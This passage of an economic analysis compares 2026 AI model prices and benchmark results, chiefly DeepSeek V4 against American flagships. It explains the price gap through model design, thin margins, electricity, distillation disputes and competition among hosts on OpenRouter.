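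V4 Pro scored 33 to 39 points lower than GPT-5.5 on three benchmarks. CTF-Archive-Diamond consists of difficult hacking challenges, and ARC-AGI-2 tests abstract reasoning on puzzles that aren't public. PortBench tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language. CAISI built PortBench and hasn't published it, so developers couldn't have trained models on its tasks.

On SWE-Bench Verified, a well-known public test of fixing bugs, V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by only 7 points. PortBench, the private test, may just be harder, which would widen the gap between weaker and stronger models. GPT-5.4 mini shows almost the same pattern as V4 Pro, with 73 percent on the public test and 41 percent on the private one, so the pattern alone doesn't show that DeepSeek trained its model for the public test.

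The Elo score combines all this into one number. CAISI's statistical model assigns each AI model an ability and each task a difficulty, and the chance of success depends on the difference between them. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. On a task V4 Pro has a 50 percent chance of solving, GPT-5.4 mini has a 43 percent chance, Opus 4.6 has 75 percent and GPT-5.5 has 93 percent. The margins of error for V4 Pro's and GPT-5.4 mini's scores overlap.

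### How far behind were the Chinese models?

CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. It performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. DeepSeek had estimated the lag at three to six months.

The size of the lag depends partly on how CAISI weighted the tests. It gave each domain the same weight, though cyber and abstract reasoning have only one benchmark each. The three tests on which V4 Pro did worst therefore carry half the total weight, while the three mathematics contests together carry a fifth. The weighting is reasonable because the mathematics tests provide so little information, but someone who mainly needed help with science would have noticed a much smaller lag.

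At the end of April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) reported scores on the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines about ten benchmarks. The three best open-weight models, all Chinese, scored 52 to 54. GPT-5.5 scored 60, and Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 57. A year earlier, the best open-weight model had trailed by 13 points.

The Chinese models were further behind on the hardest tests. On research-level physics problems, they scored 4 to 12 percent, compared with 27 percent for GPT-5.5. On difficult command-line tasks for agents, they scored 43 to 46 percent, and GPT-5.5 scored 61 percent. A developer with easy tasks could use a Chinese model and lose very little, but for hard agent work the gap in ability was large enough to affect the cost of a finished job.

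### What V4 Pro cost compared with its American equal

CAISI compared the costs of V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini on seven benchmarks. V4 Pro was cheaper on five, with costs ranging from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher. Even the largest saving, about half, was much smaller than a gap of 10 to 20 times.

CAISI counted only tasks that both models had solved, so the comparison covers work of similar quality but leaves out the cost of failed attempts. Including those attempts would probably change little, because the two models had nearly the same success rates on those seven benchmarks. CAISI excluded PortBench because its method can't handle that benchmark's scoring, and ARC-AGI-2 because of technical problems with GPT-5.4 mini.

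CAISI used V4 Pro's original list price. The promotional price was a quarter as high and soon became permanent. At that lower price, V4 Pro would have cost 65 to 88 percent less than GPT-5.4 mini on each of the seven benchmarks. CAISI's result was correct for the list price, but within weeks it greatly understated what users saved.

GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model left after CAISI excluded those that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. Excluding expensive American models makes American models look cheap, and one pair of models is a small sample for judging two countries' prices.

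The argument for CAISI's choice is that a buyer who is satisfied with V4 Pro's work doesn't need GPT-5.5. The relevant price for that buyer is that of the cheapest American model of the same quality, and GPT-5.4 mini was a good match in CAISI's own tests. The popular figure combines the saving from buying a Chinese model, which CAISI measured, with the saving from settling for a weaker one.

But the filter shouldn't have used the price per token, which is a poor guide to the cost of a job. It must have excluded Gemini 3.1 Pro, which performed well but cost $2 for input and $12 for output, according to Willison. That output price is over three times V4 Pro's list price, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro was cheaper than V4 Pro when both did the same work.

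### The bill for a whole set of benchmarks

That result comes from Artificial Analysis, which adds up what it pays to run all the tests in its index. The press widely quoted some of its figures in May. The Korean site DigitalToday listed $4,811 for Claude, $3,357 for ChatGPT, $1,071 for DeepSeek, $948 for Kimi and $544 for GLM. According to Shopifreaks' *CNBC’s Deirdre Bosa argues cheap Chinese AI could derail OpenAI* (2026), a CNBC reporter used the gap to argue that cheap Chinese models threatened the high valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

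The figures date from April, when Artificial Analysis published them for Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1. "ChatGPT" must be GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, because Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) put the cost of that setting at 30 percent less than Opus 4.7's, which comes to almost exactly $3,357. The same article gives costs for two other American options that the press left out, and they change the comparison.

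| Model and setting | Index score | Cost of running the index, dollars |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning | 60 | 3,357 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, highest reasoning | 57 | 4,811 |
| GPT-5.5, medium reasoning | 57 | about 1,200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | about 900 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 948 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52 | 1,071 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 47 | 113 |

The two most expensive American options cost 3 to 5 times as much as V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, and 6 to 9 times as much as GLM-5.1, below the commonly cited 10 to 20 times. But Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than both V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 and cost slightly less. GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning also scored higher than both, and cost 12 percent more than V4 Pro and about a quarter more than Kimi K2.6.

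In April, Chinese models were much cheaper than American flagships at their highest settings, but cost about the same as the best-value American models. Someone using Opus 4.7 at its highest setting could have saved about 80 percent by switching to either Kimi K2.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gemini scored no lower than Opus on the index.

V4 Pro cost so much because it wrote 190 million tokens during the tests, among the most of any model. By contrast, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used about 40 percent fewer tokens than GPT-5.4, so its total cost was only 20 percent higher even though each token cost twice as much.

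V4 Flash is an exception to this pattern. It generated even more tokens, 240 million, but still cost only $113, while Opus 4.7 cost 43 times as much. V4 Flash was also much weaker than Opus 4.7, but the price gap was large even against an American model of similar ability. Artificial Analysis rated V4 Flash about level with Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose output tokens cost over 50 times as much.

### DeepSeek's lead after May

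In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) began publishing the average cost per task. V4 Pro cost 4 cents, GPT-5.5 99 cents and Claude Opus 4.8 $1.78. The ratio of GPT-5.5's cost to V4 Pro's had grown from 3 to about 25 within two months.

Two changes explain almost all of the increase in the price gap from 3 times to about 25 times. DeepSeek permanently cut V4 Pro's price to a quarter of what it was, and Artificial Analysis began to count the discount for cached input, which roughly doubled DeepSeek's advantage in the earlier example of a coding agent. The new figure is closer to what developers with agents paid, since agents reuse cached text. By this measure, "10 to 20 times" was too low for V4 Pro.

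The models compared were still not equally capable. On the June version of the index, which gave more weight to agent work, V4 Pro scored 44, GPT-5.5 scored 55 and Opus 4.8 scored 56.

By August, a closer comparison was possible. Khaleej Times' *DeepSeek's new AI model is the cheapest of well-known models to run* (2026) reported that a new version of V4 Flash cost 3 cents per test and scored 50, the same as Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash. Willison described a chart on which Gemini 3.6 Flash was among the models that cost 40 cents or more per task. Gemini therefore cost at least 13 times as much for the same score, so the popular range was fair in this case.

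But V4 Flash was also far cheaper than other Chinese models. MiniMax M3, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 cost about ten times as much and scored no better. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 scored 57 and cost 86 cents, a little under half the $1.86 cost of OpenAI's higher-scoring GPT-5.6 Sol. In early August, the price gap between DeepSeek and almost everyone else was much larger than the gap between Chinese and American models in general.

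On August 26, 24/7 Wall St. (2026) reported that Z.ai's new small model, GLM-5.3-Flash, matched Kimi K3's score at 9 cents per task, about a tenth of Kimi K3's cost.

How much these savings matter depends on the work. In The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*, Claude Fable 5 cost $3.48 per task in business strategy and operations and scored 12 points higher than V4 Pro, which cost 3 cents. A company that runs a million such tasks would save almost $3.5 million with V4 Pro, but $3.45 is little to pay for a better draft if a manager will spend half an hour reading it.

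The larger Chinese models had a much smaller cost advantage in the autumn. In October, Artificial Analysis paid $2,503 to run its index on Z.ai's GLM-5.3, $5,324 on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and $8,708 on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The firm had changed the tests since April, so the totals for the two months aren't comparable, but the ratios can be compared roughly. Anthropic's flagship cost 3.5 times as much as Z.ai's, down from about 9 times in April, and OpenAI's cost about twice as much, down from 6 times. Google's Gemini 4 Argon cost $2,407, slightly less than GLM-5.3.

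## Why could Chinese developers charge so little?

As far as outsiders can tell, the main reasons were efficient design and thin profits. DeepSeek built models that do far less computing per token than their size suggests and need little memory for long conversations. Zhipu and MiniMax, two developers listed in Hong Kong, made only a small profit on running their models in the first half of 2026, and would have needed about three times the revenue to cover all their costs. Cheap electricity explains very little of the gap. American officials accuse Chinese companies of training their models on the outputs of American ones, but that would mostly lower the cost of developing a model, not running it.

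### Running a small part of a large model

A model's parameters are the numbers it learned in training. A conventional model uses all of them for every token. In a mixture of experts, the designers split most of the model into many small networks, called experts, and add a component that picks a few of them for each token, leaving the rest unused.

V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, but only 49 billion are active for any one token, according to DeepSeek's technical report. *Position* (2026), a paper on the energy cost of running AI models, uses a common rule of thumb that a model performs about two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token. The table below applies this rule to four DeepSeek models. The V3 figures are from *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026), a study of token prices, and the V4.1 Flash figures are from *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

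| Model | Total parameters, billion | Active parameters, billion | Operations per token, billion | A conventional model of the same size would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 671 | 37 | 74 | 18 times as many |
| V4 Flash | 284 | 13 | 26 | 22 times as many |
| V4 Pro | 1,600 | 49 | 98 | 33 times as many |
| V4.1 Flash, reading | 552 | 8 | 16 | 69 times as many |
| V4.1 Flash, writing | 552 | 16 | 32 | 35 times as many |

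The total for V4.1 Flash leaves out 196 billion parameters in a separate component called Engram.

These numbers give a rough estimate of each model's computing cost. Suppose a host rents an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, for $2 an hour. The chip can do about a quadrillion operations a second at best, but hosts often get only a tenth of that. At that rate, it would process about 1,000 tokens a second with V4 Pro, or 3.7 million an hour, at a cost of 54 cents per million. V4 Flash would cost 14 cents per million, and a conventional model as large as V4 Pro would cost about $18.

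Real costs differ from these estimates, partly because output costs more to produce than input and partly because a chip is often limited more by the speed of its memory than by its arithmetic. But the estimates are close enough to DeepSeek's prices, $0.87 per million output tokens for V4 Pro and $0.28 for V4 Flash, to suggest that it could charge them without a large subsidy.

DeepSeek's own prices also suggest that it had room to cut them. V4 Pro has 3.8 times as many active parameters as V4 Flash, so it should cost very roughly 3.8 times as much to run. Its original list price was 12 times Flash's, and the cut in May reduced that to 3.1 times. If DeepSeek was making money on Flash, the original price of V4 Pro was probably well above cost, and DeepSeek could cut it by three quarters with little or no loss.

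A mixture of experts reduces computation but not memory use, because all the experts have to be in memory in case a token needs them. DeepSeek stores each of the experts' parameters in half a byte, so V4 Pro fills about 800 gigabytes, the memory of ten H100 chips, before the host stores any conversations. Those ten chips cost the same whether they serve a few customers or thousands, so the design favours hosts with a lot of traffic.

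A company that hosts models for customers told Caixin that DeepSeek could cut prices because it kept its machines busy and spread the cost over a large volume of traffic, The Business Times reported in *The AI token takeover in China*. *Position* says hosts usually use 30 to 70 percent of their capacity. A host at 70 percent gets 2.3 times as many tokens from the same machines as one at 30 percent.

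American developers can use the same mixture-of-experts design, as OpenAI did in its open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their flagship models, so outsiders can't calculate how much of the price gap comes from running fewer parameters. American export controls may have given Chinese developers a stronger reason to economise. Gordon (2026) argues in *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* that the controls forced them to get more work out of weaker chips, which may have pushed their prices down.

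### Storing a long conversation

When a model generates a token, it uses a mechanism called attention to draw on the earlier ones. To avoid reprocessing the whole conversation for each new token, the host keeps a set of numbers for every earlier token. This store, called the key-value cache, grows with the conversation.

DeepSeek compares its models with a common layout in which each token takes up about 4 kilobytes of memory per layer. In a 60-layer model, a conversation of a million tokens would fill about 245 gigabytes, more than three H100s can hold. The more memory each conversation takes, the fewer customers a chip can serve at once, and the more each customer has to pay.

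V4 reduces the cache in two ways and mixes them across its layers. Compressed sparse attention merges every few tokens into one entry, then uses only the entries it scores as most relevant to the token being written. Heavily compressed attention merges much longer runs of tokens and uses all the resulting entries. Both methods also keep the most recent tokens uncompressed, since recent text usually matters most.

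For example, suppose compressed sparse attention merged every ten tokens into one entry and picked the 500 best entries for each new token. In a conversation of 50,000 tokens, it would store 5,000 entries instead of 50,000 and use a tenth of those 5,000 each time.

DeepSeek estimates that at a million tokens V4's cache is about 2 percent as large as in the common layout. That would shrink the 245 gigabytes in the example to about 5. Compared with DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, the savings at that length are:

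| Model | Computing per token, percent of V3.2 | Cache, percent of V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro | 27 | 10 |
| V4 Flash | 10 | 7 |

These are the developer's own figures, and *Position* describes them as awaiting third-party replication. They are also for the longest conversations V4 can handle. Attention is a much smaller share of the computing in a short conversation, and V4 Pro has more active parameters than V3.2, so it may well need more computing than V3.2 to answer a short question.

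The smaller cache helps explain why DeepSeek charges so little for cached text and nothing extra for very long prompts. A small cache is cheap to store, and DeepSeek's system can keep it on disk instead of in the chips' much more expensive memory.

DeepSeek went further in September with V4.1 Flash, which uses half as many active parameters to read a prompt as to write an answer. This suits agents because they read far more than they write. V4.1 Flash has almost twice as many parameters as V4 Flash, but in one step of the earlier coding agent example, it needs about 28 percent fewer operations to process the new input and write the output, not counting attention.

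### Electricity

Gordon also attributes low Chinese prices partly to cheaper power. China has invested heavily in generation and transmission, which makes it easier to add data centres, while new ones in the United States often meet political resistance.

But electricity is a small part of the price of an American flagship. *Position* collects measurements for models with about 65 billion parameters. A conventional model used about 3.5 joules per token, and one with an earlier form of DeepSeek's compressed cache used about 1.1. At 3.5 joules, a million tokens take about one kilowatt-hour. With the industry's average overhead of 56 percent for cooling and other equipment, and at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs about 15 cents.

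Even if GPT-5.5 used ten times as much energy as the conventional model, free electricity would have saved OpenAI only $1.50 per million output tokens, compared with a price of $30. Electricity matters more for the cheapest models. At 1.1 joules per token, it would cost about 5 cents per million tokens, a noticeable share of V4 Flash's output price of 28 cents.

*Position* makes a better argument that power matters. A data centre can't produce more tokens than its power supply allows, however many chips it has, so a power shortage can raise prices even if each kilowatt-hour is cheap. In April 2026 the paper found a gap of 3 to 30 times between American and Chinese output prices, or about 5 to 10 times between models of a similar class. It treats the gap as consistent with differences in infrastructure and efficiency, but doesn't claim that they caused it.

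That caution is justified, because the models also differed in quality and speed, and the companies differed in their discounts and business strategies. According to the paper, the gap appears across at least four Chinese companies and three American ones, so a single company's strategy can't fully explain it. But a price war among all the Chinese companies would produce the same pattern. And since output prices differed 27-fold among Chinese models in May, something other than the country's power supply must have had a large effect.

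### Chips and the cost of training

Cheap chips are also a weak explanation for the low prices. George Chen, a partner at the consultancy the Asia Group, told Gordon that a Chinese company could buy ten local chips for the price of one from Nvidia. That saves money only if the ten do more work than the one. Hu Jian, a co-founder of the Chinese host SiliconFlow, told Caixin that the turning point for token prices would come when Chinese chips achieved breakthroughs in performance and supply, which suggests they hadn't done so by mid-2026.

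Meanwhile, hardware was getting more expensive. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors that server costs had more than doubled since January 2025.

Du's study tests whether Chinese companies paid less for the computing they used in training. On average, Chinese models cost slightly more per operation than American ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.228). OpenAI spent an estimated $340 million on training GPT-4.5, 63 times the $5.4 million for DeepSeek V3, but GPT-4.5 took about 115 times as many operations. On these figures, DeepSeek paid almost twice as much per operation as OpenAI, so cheap computing can't be why V3 cost less to train.

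The evidence doesn't fully support Du's conclusion that the gap came from architecture, and in particular from the mixture of experts. Du calculates that this design reduced V3's computing 18-fold. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether GPT-4.5 used it too, but even if it didn't, the design would still leave a factor of about 6 in the gap. Part of that is presumably because OpenAI chose to train a larger model on more data. The $5.4 million is also less than the full cost of developing V3, because it leaves out earlier research, failed experiments and the data.

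Training costs are also a poor guide to what a token should cost. In Du's sample of 18 models, a 1 percent higher training cost was associated with a 0.43 percent higher inference price. At that rate, a 63-fold gap in training cost would mean a 6-fold gap in price. But the estimate is only borderline significant, and models that cost more to train tend to be larger and better. Larger models cost more to run and buyers will pay more for better ones, so prices would tend to rise with training cost even if developers ignored what they had spent on training.

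Lower wages for engineers could make development cheaper too, but a finished model needs few people to run it.

### How much money the developers made

Zhipu, which makes the GLM models and is known abroad as Z.ai, sold API access for more than the direct cost of providing it in the first half of 2026. Its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) shows revenue of 954 million yuan and a gross profit of 252 million, which is what remains after the direct costs of serving customers but before research and other overheads. API sales brought in about 87 percent of revenue, and their gross margin rose from -0.4 percent a year earlier to 24.6 percent, according to Huxiu's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026).

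Zhipu sold API access at slightly below cost in the first half of 2025, but a year later it no longer did so on average. The margin still fell far short of covering its research spending of 2.1 billion yuan, which was more than twice the company's revenue.

MiniMax was in a similar position, reporting a gross margin of 17.9 percent for the same half-year, up from 12.1 percent (MiniMax, 2026). That figure includes its consumer apps, so the margin on its API could be higher or lower.

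The table below shows how much more each company would have had to charge to break even while selling the same amount. The fourth row shows the cost of Claude Opus 4.7 in the earlier coding agent example divided by the cost of each company's model. The last row shows the same ratio if the company had charged its break-even price.

| | Zhipu (GLM-5.1) | MiniMax (M2.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, first half of 2026 | 954 million yuan | $116.6 million |
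| Adjusted net loss | 1.96 billion yuan | $293.0 million |
| Price needed to break even, times the actual price | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Opus 4.7 cost this many times as much | 3.1 | 13 |
| The same at the break-even price | 1.0 | 3.8 |

By this measure, Zhipu's losses were large enough to explain its whole price advantage on agent work. If MiniMax had charged enough to cover its losses, Opus would still have cost almost four times as much. The calculation is crude because customers would have bought less at three times the price, and Anthropic's prices may not have covered all of its costs either.

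The result also depends heavily on sales volume, because research costs about the same however many tokens a company sells. Zhipu's API platform brought in about 900 million yuan in August, nearly as much as the whole company had brought in during the first half of the year. If research spending and the margin had stayed the same, prices only about 15 percent higher would have covered Zhipu's research and the cost of serving customers that month.

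Losing money early can therefore make sense for a company that expects to grow. Analysts at J.P. Morgan expected Zhipu to make an adjusted profit by 2028, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026).

DeepSeek charged the lowest prices of all, but it is a private company and no comparable accounts are available. The argument that it could afford these prices is based on the design of its models and the heavy use of its machines.

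Publishing the weights also keeps margins low, because rival hosts can sell the same model without having paid to develop it. As Ameya Kanitkar of the AI measurement company Larridin told Gordon, the only costs that matter then are "GPUs and energy", while Anthropic has to include research in its prices. If Zhipu charged far more than it costs to run GLM, customers could move to another host.

That limit doesn't make every open-weight model cheap, though. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, the same as Anthropic charged for Claude Sonnet 4.6. K3 was the largest open model released up to that point, so rivals also had to pay a lot to run it.

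Part of the price gap may come from high American margins. When OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for its reasoning model o1, DeepSeek charged $0.55 for its rival model, R1. Du argues that OpenAI's price must have reflected market power, because if reasoning were inherently expensive, no company could profitably offer it at $0.55. But Du doesn't show that DeepSeek made a profit on R1 or that the two models cost about the same to run, and the argument depends on both.

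### Prices went up in China

In the simplest subsidy explanation, Chinese companies sold tokens cheaply to win users and planned to raise prices later. Gordon says they were willing to give up profit for market share. Zaobao's *中国AI企业智谱上半年营收逊于预期 亏损局面仍在持续* (2026) reports that Bloomberg described Chinese start-ups as fighting a price war for market share.

But in early 2026, while Chinese models were overtaking American ones on OpenRouter, several Chinese companies raised their prices, as The Business Times reported:

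| Company | When | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | First quarter, compared with the previous quarter | 83 percent for its API |
| Tencent Cloud | March | More than 430 percent for core models |
| Alibaba Cloud | Announced in March | 5 to 34 percent for some AI computing services |
| ByteDance | June 23 | 100 percent for Doubao 2.1, compared with the previous version |

Zhipu raised prices by 83 percent, which suggests that it was not short of customers. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, said that calls to its models still grew more than fourfold in the quarter. Cui Tingting, an analyst at the research firm IDC, attributed price increases at cloud companies to a supply shortage. Demand from agents and coding tools had grown faster than companies could buy chips and memory.

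The price increases are good evidence that not all companies were cutting prices to win users in the first half of 2026, but they don't show that earlier prices had covered costs. Tencent Cloud raised the prices of its core models to at least 5.3 times their earlier level, so the earlier prices were probably either below cost or far below what customers were willing to pay. Zhipu's API margin also suggests underpricing, since it was slightly negative a year earlier and still only 24.6 percent after the increase. Chinese companies seem to have been withdrawing a subsidy during this period, at least in their home market.

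DeepSeek cut V4 Pro to a quarter of its original price in May. The shortage affected all Chinese developers, so it can't explain why DeepSeek cut prices while the others raised them. A model that needs less memory and computing per token is an obvious advantage when both are scarce.

### Did copying American models make them cheap?

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. Companies routinely use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models. DeepSeek used a version of this for V4, according to its technical report. It trained separate specialist models for subjects such as mathematics and coding, then used them to train a single model.

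American companies and officials accuse Chinese developers of distilling American models without permission. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic identified the companies partly from internet addresses and data about the requests. It said MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

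OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a House committee. An analysis in Just Security, a law and policy site, concluded that China's efficiency gains didn't come from engineering alone. In April the White House accused mostly China-based groups of industrial-scale distillation. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, argued that the abilities of distilled models might not last as American companies got better at blocking the practice, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

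In September, three American security agencies made the most direct claim about cost, saying that distillation significantly reduced the time and money needed to train a leading model. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six Chinese companies and called distillation the core of their development strategy. It also said DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million was misleading because it left out the true cost of data that DeepSeek had obtained through distillation.

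The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, and DeepSeek had released R1 early that year. The agencies may have been thinking of later updates to V3.

The Chinese commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. It said distillation was common, including among American companies, and accused the United States of applying a double standard. Chen and Li (2026) report this reply in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, written for the state-run Global Times, and add that the agencies provided no evidence.

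In a separate dispute in July, Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3. Moonshot credited its own changes to the model's architecture, according to The Indian Express's *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes*. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that outside researchers said the claim lacked evidence.

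Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and some critics saw Anthropic's complaint as an attempt to get tighter regulation of Chinese rivals, according to *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*. Still, Anthropic gave specific numbers and methods, and the ministry defended distillation as normal. Some Chinese developers probably trained on American models' outputs, but it is much less clear how much they gained from it.

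Buying the outputs would have been cheap. If each of the 13 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to MiniMax had 10,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output, they would have cost about $780,000 at Claude Sonnet 4.6's list price, less than 0.3% of MiniMax's half-year loss of $293 million. Resellers in China reportedly offered Claude for as little as a tenth of the normal price, though some secretly substituted weaker models. The main saving would come from the human work and research that the outputs replaced, which is much harder to estimate.

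Even a large saving of that kind wouldn't directly lower the cost of running a model, because two models with the same design cost the same to run per token, whether or not one was distilled from Claude. Distillation could still lower prices indirectly. It would leave a developer with less research to pay for, although Zhipu, one of the six companies the agencies named, spent heavily on research anyway. It could also make a small model good enough to replace a larger one, so that a developer could sell work of the same quality at the small model's price.

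The amount of alleged copying doesn't match the prices very well. Anthropic attributed about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, less than 1 percent of the total, and more than 3.4 million to Moonshot. Yet in May, output from Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 cost 14 times as much as output from DeepSeek's V4 Flash.

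## How does competition between hosts affect price and quality?

Competition between hosts made some Chinese models a little cheaper, but it explains little of the price gap with the American flagship models. In June 2026, the cheapest host of Kimi K2.6 charged about a fifth less than Moonshot, the model's developer. Every other host of V4 Pro charged much more than DeepSeek, which developed it. Hosts of the same model often differed more in speed than in price, and some made more errors than the developer's own service.

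### From published weights to a user's request

To offer an open-weight model, a host downloads the parameters, runs them on its chips with software that serves many customers at once, and sets its own price. It may sell access directly or through a marketplace such as OpenRouter, or do both.

A closed model can also have more than one seller. In one of OpenRouter's examples, a request for GPT-5.5 goes to OpenAI first, then to Microsoft's Azure cloud service if that fails. But OpenAI decides who may sell GPT-5.5 and on what terms, so nobody can undercut OpenAI without its consent.

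### How OpenRouter chooses a host

OpenRouter's default settings favoured cheap hosts during the spring. As OpenRouter described them in May, it first passed over any host that had had a significant outage in the last 30 seconds. It then picked at random from the cheapest of the remaining hosts, weighting each by the inverse square of its price. A host that charged twice as much as another was therefore a quarter as likely to get the request.

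Suppose three hosts offer the same model at $1, $2 and $3 per million tokens:

| Price | Weight | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1 | 73% |
| $2 | 1/4 | 18% |
| $3 | 1/9 | 8% |

The average request would cost $1.35 per million tokens, compared with $2 if OpenRouter had spread the requests evenly.

This rule rewards price cuts only up to a point. If the $2 host halved its price, its share would rise from 18 to 47 percent. It would earn 29 percent more revenue but process 2.6 times as many tokens. The cut would raise its profit only if a million tokens cost it less than about 37 cents to produce.

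The inverse-square rule did not cover all traffic even in the spring. From March 12, when a request let the model call outside tools, OpenRouter ranked hosts by quality and used price only to order hosts of similar quality. Such requests accounted for roughly half of OpenRouter's tokens by April.

By late November, OpenRouter had dropped the rule. It now estimates what a good response would cost from each host, taking into account speed, failures and the price customers pay after caching. A faster host can charge more and still get the request. The change probably dates from around October 28, when OpenRouter published the post "How we rebuilt provider routing", listed in Plushcap's *OpenRouter Blog*.

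Under either version of the routing rule, a developer who asks for Claude gets Claude, however cheap Kimi is. OpenRouter chooses the model only if the developer asks it to. The rule therefore can't have directly caused the switch to Chinese models, though it did lower the average price of using them.

### The hosts of Kimi K2.6

Token Monopoly's *Best value Kimi K2.6 API providers*, a price tracker's page from June 2026, lists 22 hosts, including Moonshot, and the table shows twelve of them. The speeds come from Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.6 API 제공업체 벤치마킹 및 분석*, which measured them later in the year than the prices. Context length is the most text the model can take into account at once. Precision is the number format in which the host stores the model's parameters, and the digit is the number of bits per parameter.

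| Host | Input, dollars per million tokens | Output, dollars per million tokens | Context, tokens | Precision | Speed, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Io Net | 0.68 | 3.41 | 262,000 | int4 | no result |
| Parasail | 0.75 | 3.50 | 262,000 | int4 | 167 |
| DeepInfra | 0.75 | 3.50 | 262,000 | fp4 | 45 |
| Novita | 0.80 | 3.40 | 262,000 | not given | 87 |
| SiliconFlow | 0.77 | 4.00 | 262,000 | fp8 | 28 |
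| StreamLake | 0.85 | 3.60 | 256,000 | not given | no result |
| Moonshot | 0.95 | 4.00 | 262,000 | int4 | 36 |
| Baseten | 0.95 | 4.00 | 262,000 | fp4 | 192 |
| Nebius | 0.95 | 4.00 | 262,000 | int4 | 226 |
| Fireworks | 0.95 | 4.00 | 262,000 | not given | 73 |
| Venice | 0.85 | 4.66 | 256,000 | int4 | no result |
| Together | 1.20 | 4.50 | 262,000 | not given | no result |

Eleven hosts charged less for Kimi K2.6 than Moonshot's own service, seven charged the same and three charged more, assuming five input tokens for every output token and no caching. Io Net, the cheapest, charged $1.14 per million tokens, 22 percent less than Moonshot's $1.46. That saving is small next to the gap with Claude Opus 4.7, which cost about six times Moonshot's price.

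Speed varied far more than price. Nebius charged the same as Moonshot but generated six times as many tokens per second. In Artificial Analysis' test, a 500-token answer took 23 seconds on Azure, 140 on Moonshot's own service and 181 on SiliconFlow, including the time the model spent reasoning. More expensive hosts weren't reliably faster. CoreWeave had the lowest blended price and was the fourth fastest host when Artificial Analysis took its measurements.

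The same host's speed can vary a lot. In a comparison by DeepInfra, which is one of the hosts, Parasail generated 21 tokens per second and DeepInfra 16. Artificial Analysis reported 167 and 45. The two cheapest hosts in DeepInfra's comparison were also among the slowest, so a developer could have drawn opposite conclusions about price and speed from the two lists.

### DeepSeek undercut its own hosts

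DeepSeek, the developer of DeepSeek V4 Pro, was the cheapest of the 15 hosts that Token Monopoly's *Best value DeepSeek V4 Pro API providers* listed for the model in June. It charged $0.51 per million tokens for the same mix of input and output. Baidu was second at $0.89, and DeepInfra charged $1.52. Io Net, the cheapest host of Kimi K2.6, was the most expensive at $4.63.

Most of the other hosts had not followed DeepSeek's 75 percent price cut. Parasail and Fireworks still charged DeepSeek's original list price of $1.74 for input and $3.48 for output, and five more hosts were within about 10 percent of it. They may have been unable to run the model as cheaply as DeepSeek, which designed it and had enough traffic to keep its machines busy. The hosts' prices are also consistent with DeepSeek accepting little or no profit at the new price.

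The price gap therefore depends heavily on the host. GPT-5.5's output cost 34 times as much as V4 Pro's when V4 Pro ran on DeepSeek's own service, 11.5 times as much when it ran on DeepInfra, and 8.6 times as much when it ran on Fireworks. A company that refused to send its data to China couldn't use DeepSeek's service, so it couldn't get the lowest of these prices.

The difference is even larger for agents, because DeepSeek charges very little for cached text. DeepInfra later listed cached input for V4 Pro at $0.10 per million tokens, nearly 28 times DeepSeek's promotional price. If DeepInfra charged the same in June, the coding agent step from the earlier example would have cost 1.36 cents there, compared with 0.32 cents on DeepSeek. GPT-5.5 would then have cost about 6 times as much as V4 Pro on DeepInfra, compared with 24 times as much as V4 Pro on DeepSeek.

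### A study of 29 hosts

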